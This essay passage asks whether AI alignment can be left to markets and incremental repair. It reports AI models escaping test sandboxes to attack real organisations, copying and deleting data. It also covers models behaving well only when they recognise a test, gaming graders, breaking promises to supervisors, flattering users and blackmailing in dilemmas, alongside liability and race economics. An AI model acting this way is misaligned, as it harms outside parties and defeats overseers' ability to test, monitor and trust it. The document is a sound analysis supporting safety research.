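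The most useful evidence is how much harm a fault did before anyone noticed it, and whether the fix works outside the tests developers used to make it. The number of fixes does little to settle the question, because both sides expect developers to fix many faults.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search took a day to find that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

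Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one, copying user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the organisations affected had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

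The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

Some incidents involving OpenAI's agents took months to become public. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Other agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known about this long before the public did.

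| Incident | Happened | Disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | September | about 8 months |
| Other Claude models broke into three organisations | from April | 30 July | up to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents took over a wiki | by May | September | over 3 months |
| OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal | June | September | about 3 months |
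| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 21 July | under 3 weeks |

Society recovered from all of these incidents, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. But nobody can take back copied data, so the incidents were "recoverable" only in the sense that the damage was small.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think the incidents support their view that AI becomes dangerous gradually. They point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had paid too little attention to what could go wrong during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take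 basic precautions. They would still rather put extra money into controlling agents from outside than into alignment.

But someone who wants alignment solved first can point out that Anthropic went looking only because a rival had disclosed a breach, and that it found the evidence because its models had not tried to hide what they did. A more capable model that did hide its actions might have escaped the search. The models were also only trying to finish an exercise, so anyone would expect the harm to be small.

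Both readings are reasonable, but the details complicate the first. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, although it had already seen milder versions of the same faults. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices with competitors after earlier describing the practice as unethical.

### Finding the cause

Anthropic's first diagnosis was also wrong in an important respect. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. LeCun similarly blamed the Hugging Face breach on leaky sandboxes.

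By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

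A sealed sandbox would still have prevented the incidents, and Anthropic has improved its sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. Prompts should tell a model that it "should not access the internet", instead of claiming that it can't.

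These changes are sensible, but another of the company's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, and the reasoning in this case led it to classify the setting as simulated.

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but suspects that cheating during training contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 practice tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack outside systems and tamper with its own scoring. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

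Developers can look for cheating long before a model attacks anybody, which is encouraging for people who want to fix problems as they appear. But somebody has to act on what they find. Anthropic's automated checks flagged some faulty training tasks, and human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### A better model or a better test-taker

The newest Claude models do much better in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent. If the model behaves as well outside the tests, developers found a serious fault and nearly removed it within months.

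However, Mythos 5.2's outputs also express suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will score well even if it behaves badly elsewhere.

Suppose a model would leave the sandbox in 39 per cent of real situations but behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. If it recognised half the tests, it would score 19.5 per cent. To score 3.1 per cent, it would have to recognise about 92 per cent of them. So recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised nearly all the tests and always behaved well when it did.

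That is more plausible than it sounds. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. However, the institute used a different test, and a model that considers this possibility does not necessarily behave well because of it. Better training probably accounts for some of the fall, but the score alone does not show how much.

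XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree on whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. However, Mythos 5 had also written that its setting was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

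Researchers have often dealt with this uncertainty by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is now working on ways to detect misbehaviour from models' internal activity. The UK institute also concludes that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

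### Whether repairs carry over

Even a genuine repair is of limited use if it works only in situations like those developers trained on. The best evidence that repairs can work in other situations comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of the blackmail problem that Leike counts among Anthropic's successes.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then tried several kinds of training:

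- About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.
- Similar examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent.
- Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave good advice reduced it to about 1 per cent. This required a 28th as much text as getting the same result from examples that resembled the test.

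The last result is surprising because the training conversations gave the model no tools and no dilemma of its own. In other experiments, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make a model harmless.

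Besides being inefficient, training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first model whose blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so its low blackmail rate made it look better aligned than it was.

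The researchers also attribute the blackmail problem to Claude's earlier safety training, almost all of which consisted of ordinary chats. That training had been enough while people mostly used Claude to chat, but it was not enough once Claude began to act through software tools. Another new kind of use could expose another gap in the same way.

This is good evidence that some training carries over to very different situations, but it is weaker evidence about stronger systems because the experiments used small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how well they work as models grow. They also don't claim that the methods prevent reward hacking when training encourages it. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found did carry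 over to larger models, but those models were still small.

Lindsey gave a less favourable assessment in December, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over and some didn't. But developers can tell which training carries over only by testing a model in situations unlike its training, and they can't test every situation.

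### Safe because it is weak

A company can have good reason to call a model safe even if it can't show that its repairs work, because the model may be unable to do catastrophic harm.

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say the company did not make them change any conclusion.

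If METR is right, the finding is reassuring about the models it covered but not about their successors. As models become more capable, the main reason for thinking the risk is low weakens, and safety depends more on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

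Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of the recent incidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring such risks. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

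### How long developers have

Anthropic develops new systems quickly enough for a three-month delay to matter. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and by 23 September METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). When Anthropic published its analysis of what Mythos 5 had done in the UK tests, on 23 October, that model was two versions behind, counting the one still in testing.

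Anthropic can sometimes correct a fault much faster. In February its staff noticed a model in training adding notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, which suggested that it was learning to please a grader. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. But by spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. During a month-long freeze on changes, it flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems from cheating to simple breakage.

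Whether this gets harder depends largely on how fast AI improves, and the evidence on that is mixed. In November METR analysed OpenAI's records of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) estimates that the prediction error, or loss, of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, the three months before Australia learned of the Medicare breach would bring as much improvement as 21 months did before.

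That comparison probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model that predicts code better does not become more dangerous at the same rate. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal measure of ability had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of changes to its code still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies measured different things, so both findings could be correct. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

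Developers may also notice too late that progress has reached a dangerous stage. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

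### What would change each side's mind

Both sides can fit almost any incident to their view. Those who would defer alignment can treat every discovered fault as proof that developers discover faults, while those who think alignment must come first can answer every successful repair by saying that the dangerous fault has not appeared yet. To learn anything from the next generation of models, each side needs to say beforehand what evidence would count against its view.

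People who would leave alignment for later should become less confident if a serious fault appears that had no milder version in earlier models, or if a model hides its misconduct for months. It would be stronger evidence against waiting if a fault that developers thought they had removed returned in a stronger model, because that would undermine the expectation that repairs carry over to later models. The case for waiting would also weaken if companies kept taking longer to find and explain failures than to build the next model.

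People who want alignment first should become more confident in deferral if developers regularly found serious faults before anyone outside was harmed, and fixed them with methods that kept working for several generations of models. Models would also need to keep behaving well in ordinary work, where nothing indicates a test. It would be especially persuasive if, before releasing a model, a company published predictions of how it would misbehave, and they matched what happened in real use.

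Developers could also run an experiment in which one team trains a fault into a model, as Anthropic did with the 80 practice tasks, and a second team looks for it with the company's usual tests without knowing what it is. If the second team kept finding such faults as models became more capable, the case for fixing problems as they appear would be much stronger. If it found fewer with each generation, developers would have a reason to stop relying on those tests before a real fault got past them.

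## Can customers recognise and reward an aligned system?

AI companies can test their models for months and search the records of everything the models did, and they still miss serious faults. Customers see only a reply or a finished piece of work, and a badly aligned system may produce one that looks just as good as an aligned system's. The market can reward alignment only if customers can tell the difference.

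### Used cars and coding assistants

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained what happens when buyers can't judge quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer doesn't, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

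The market can even disappear. Suppose used cars are worth between nothing and $20,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth an average of only $5,625 to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no cars are sold.

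Suppose two coding assistants look identical in use, and each does $100 worth of work a month for a customer. The careless one sometimes rigs a test, which causes an average of $30 a month in losses that the customer never traces to it, so it is worth $70 a month. It costs $50 a month to supply. The careful one doesn't rig tests, but aligning it adds $10 a month, so it costs $60 to supply.

If customers could tell a careful assistant from a careless one, they would pay up to $100 for the careful one and $70 for the careless one. The careful company would earn $40 per customer and the careless company $20. But if customers know only that half the assistants on the market are careful, they will pay up to $85 for either, so the careful company earns $25 and the careless one $35. Every careful company can then earn $10 more by dropping the alignment work. Once they all do, customers will pay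 only $70 and each company will earn $20, half of what it could have earned from a careful product that customers recognised.

The problem may be worse for AI than for used cars. Akerlof's buyers know roughly how common lemons are, whereas a customer who has never heard of rigged tests would pay the full $100 for the careless assistant. An AI company also may not know how well aligned its own model is, while the owner of a used car knows what is wrong with it.

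The example works only while the fault stays hidden. Companies have strong reason to fix faults that annoy customers, such as deleted files and made-up facts. But customers may also notice a fault and enjoy it. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

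In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's sycophancy partly to its customers' ratings. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training, and users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

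Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. The update did well in automated tests, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reaction. It later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

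People who trust the market can fairly point out that the fault lasted only a few days. It also drew attention that no company wants. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it a big story and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. But the update was easy to catch because it was extreme. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who suspects that a chatbot may be flattering them. This user soon recognises a very sycophantic chatbot and stops trusting it. They are much safer than a user who suspects nothing, but a less obviously sycophantic chatbot can still lead them into false beliefs.

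### Whether people prefer flattery

Milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

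They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how people react to this. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of the quarrels and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. The second experiment also varied whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the flattering reply than after the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

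| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the flattering AI more, by 6 to 9 per cent in the first and third experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that people called the AI objective or fair about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them. They were seeking an outside opinion and could not tell that the flattering AI hadn't given them one.

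The comparison is rather lopsided, however, because the critical chatbot was told to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It is not surprising that people preferred flattery to that, and the experiments included no neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who wanted objective advice were more likely to choose the challenging one.

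Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less demand for flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, sometimes after talking to an ordinary chatbot and sometimes after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that could be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann then tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the option the user was already leaning towards than against it, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

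The ordinary chatbot's flattery also did less harm than expected. It brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, though 82 per cent of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them apart. A chatbot that favours its user's view can still mention something the user had overlooked.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions, from strict accuracy to outright flattery, and measured how often it stuck to a correct answer when a user kept disputing it. The accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most flattering version 9 per cent. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss politics or improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying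 than the others, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

Ordinary chatbots may already be about as sycophantic as customers like. A company that adds more flattery gains nothing and may get bad publicity, but one that removes it gets worse ratings. The market would keep sycophancy roughly where it is. This could change if a company found a way to disagree with people that they didn't mind, since customers may object more to an accurate chatbot's manner than to its accuracy. They seem unlikely to tire of flattery on their own. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it.

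### Training to please the judge

A model that learns to please its users has learned, more generally, to produce whatever its judge rewards. In training, the judge is usually a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's work. A model that does what its developers intended is hard to tell from one that works out what the grader rewards and does that, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

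Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, took four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set of documents, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones, while another set reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave the copies ordinary programming tasks and checked which quotation marks they used.

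Later snapshots sided with the grader more often, whether it conflicted with the company's leadership, the users or an invented European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between the users and the leadership, the results changed much less during training, so the shift towards the grader is unlikely to be just a result of later snapshots absorbing documents better.

The researchers also tested honesty this way. A copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Copies of a late snapshot broke it 87 per cent of the time if their documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leaders wanted honesty. They broke it 9 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted finished tasks. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per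 cent. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it had learned that honesty would score well.

The evidence comes from a single training run of an old model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weak on some of those tasks. OpenAI also never sold these snapshots. But the result fits the way developers train models, and Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

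Customers will have trouble correcting a system that has learned to satisfy its graders without doing the work properly, because customers, like graders, reward the work they can see. A coding assistant that has learned to make tests pass by any means will satisfy the grader during training and later an online shop owner who uses it. When companies train on customers' ratings, as OpenAI did, the customers become graders.

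Customers can still notice faults that a company's graders and tests have missed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and early users exposed the problem within days. But customers can't help much when a fault doesn't show in the finished work.

### What business customers can check

Businesses are probably better judges than people who want advice about a quarrel. Anthropic's executives say that businesses choose Claude because it is reliable and does what they ask. Anthropic sells Claude, but the claim is plausible because an agent that ignores instructions wastes its customer's money. Businesses also buy the same service month after month, can test it on tasks whose answers they already know, and can switch to a competitor.

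Transluce found that coding agents seriously weakened the checks on their work in 1.9 per cent of publicly collected sessions. At that rate, a business that carefully examined 100 sessions would have about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one case. But to have an 80 per cent chance of reliably distinguishing a supplier with that rate from one with half that rate, the business would have to examine about 2,400 sessions from each, which a bank might do but the online shop would not.

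Commercial pressure should therefore work best on cheating that programmers catch in their own projects, which fits Greenblatt's forecast that overselling would decline. But Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

### Guarantees, brand names and certificates

Akerlof also described guarantees and brand names as ways markets cope with hidden quality. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the product turns out to be bad, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the company's other products. Both would help with deleted files, but they do little about a rigged test that nobody discovers, because the customer doesn't know there is a reason to make a claim or retaliate.

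Licences and certificates are more promising, because they let an expert do the checking for everyone. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's training, so they rely on a licence. One laboratory could likewise examine the 2,400 sessions and publish the result for all the small businesses that can't examine them themselves.

Outsiders can already test models for sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models using the same access as paying customers, and Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests before release. But customers who know about a fault may still enjoy it or be swayed by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but left them just as convinced that they were in the right.

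Alignment as a whole is much harder to certify. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies mostly on what they disclose, such as their safety policies, risk assessments and whistleblower protections, and partly on public test scores. An index like this helps a buyer learn whether a company has published a safety plan, but not whether its models would behave well when nobody is checking. More alignment tests wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that aims to please its grader would do well on those too.

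Højmark and colleagues' method gets closer to the hidden quality, but an outside certifier couldn't use it without the company's help. The snapshots came from inside OpenAI, and the researchers trained 36 altered copies of each one for the programming-style tests alone. They are also unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might recognise that somebody had planted the information.

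An imperfect certificate can still change what companies do. Suppose half the coding assistants on the market are careful and all of those pass the test. A careful assistant is worth $100 to customers and a careless one $70, but customers see only whether an assistant is certified, so they pay the average value of assistants with or without a certificate. If 20 per cent of careless assistants also pass, a certified assistant sells for $95 and an uncertified one for $70. A careless company can then expect $75 on average, so being careful brings in $20 more and costs only $10. If half the careless assistants pass, the advantage shrinks to $10, and at 60 per cent it is $7.50, which no longer covers the cost of alignment.

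In this example, the test has to fail more than half of the careless products, even after companies know what is in it. Otherwise, a company could train its model on near-copies of the test, as Anthropic once did with a blackmail test, and raise the score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. A certifier would therefore have to keep its tests secret and replace them often.

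## Do AI companies bear the cost of the harm they risk?

Even a certificate that no company could cheat would mainly protect people who buy AI systems, because buyers have little reason to pay for other people's safety. The Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached were not using that agent. Harm of this kind is an externality, like the danger bad brakes pose to pedestrians.

The usual remedy is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it does. But a company can pay only what it has, and the disasters people fear most from AI would cost far more.

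### The limit set by bankruptcy

Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if they can't pay the full amount a court has awarded against them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, since either would take everything they have. Similarly, an electricity company worth a hundred million dollars might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

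Let *x* be what a company spends on safety, *p*(*x*) the chance of a disaster, *D* the damage and *A* the company's assets. Society does best if the company chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *D*

A company that cares only about its own money instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*D*, *A*)

where min(*D*, *A*) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose a disaster would do $5,000 billion of damage, and its chance is 0.01 × e^(−*x*/10), with *x* in billions. The chance is then 1 per cent if the company spends nothing, and falls by about a tenth with each extra billion. These numbers are only illustrative.

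| Company's assets ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 0.5% | 25 |
| 5,000 or more | 16.1 | 0.2% | 10 |

The last row, 10 × ln 5, is also the best choice for society. The first billion dollars of spending would save society $4.8 billion in expected losses but would save a company worth a trillion dollars only $0.95 billion, so the company spends nothing.

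The limit also affects whether a company builds the system at all. Suppose the project would earn $20 billion in profit. Even with the best possible precautions, it would cost society $26 billion in safety spending and expected harm, so nobody should build it. But the trillion-dollar company expects to lose only $10 billion, so it goes ahead.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, making the same point about a real company. Ball imagines that somebody uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them money now. His example is misuse, but a misaligned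 system could do as much damage.

Baker thinks "little incentive" is an overstatement. He gives the attack a 1 in 10,000 chance and assumes that owing $400 billion would put Anthropic out of business. Society's expected loss is then $500 million and the company's is $40 million. But the first precautions usually do the most good, so in Baker's model the company still spends about $13 million, compared with the $35 million that would be best for society. That is over a third of the right amount, even though the company's expected loss is only about a twelfth of society's. The remaining expected harm is still about twelve times what it would be if the company spent the full $35 million.

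Courts could not make an AI company pay in full for some of the harms it risks causing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, calls these harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stops the courts from working. Even if a disaster killed only a million people, no company or insurance policy could cover the damages. Askell and colleagues add that people not yet born can't penalise a company for what it does to them.

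### What rivals add

Bankruptcy may not be the main problem, though. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expected it to be but concluded otherwise. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, points out that a $20 billion bill would not ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. The bankruptcy model also leaves out future profits and everything that founders want besides money. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

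That is probably right, but a $20 billion disaster is small compared with the others in this debate. In a $5 trillion disaster, the limit would also affect much richer companies.

Trout thinks competition distorts companies' choices more. Companies win business by fixing faults that put customers off, but they gain no comparable advantage from work on rare catastrophes. A start-up that is losing money quickly has more reason to fear falling behind next year than a lawsuit that will probably never come. Companies also have less reason to fund safety research because rivals can often use the results without paying for them.

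*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In a simple version, each team has a skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

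Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With *n* teams, each does best to choose a safety level of *s* = 1/(*n* × *e*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If their enmity fell by half, both would choose complete safety. Five bitter enemies each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Adding teams makes each one less careful because its own caution is less likely to affect the outcome.

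This race is more dangerous if the teams know one another's skill, because close rivals then know that they are close and take more risks. A leader who is ahead by Δ chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to complete safety. If it chose any more, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety to overtake. Two bitter enemies are on average a third of a point apart, so the leader's safety averages a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

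Enmity between governments matters, as well as enmity between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### When companies can cooperate

Askell and colleagues describe safety under competition as a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is a simple case. Such problems can be good for the public, as when companies fight a price war and customers benefit. Companies that agree on a minimum level of safety can still compete over everything else.

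They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to something in the earlier example of two AI companies, in which each earned 3 if both took care and 1 if both rushed. If only one rushed, it earned 4 and the careful company earned 0.

| Factor | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if all take care | Raises the 3 |
| Low exposure: a company that takes care alone loses little | Raises the 0 |
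| Low advantage: a company that rushes alone gains little | Lowers the 4 |
| Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if all rush | Lowers the 1 |
| High trust | Each company expects the other to take care |

With the original numbers, a company earns 1 more by rushing, whether or not its rival does, so trusting its rival to take care gives it no reason to do the same. But suppose a company that rushed alone earned only 2, perhaps because a regulator fined it. Each company would then do better by taking care if it thought its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to do so too.

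Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

### Two recent models and their disagreement

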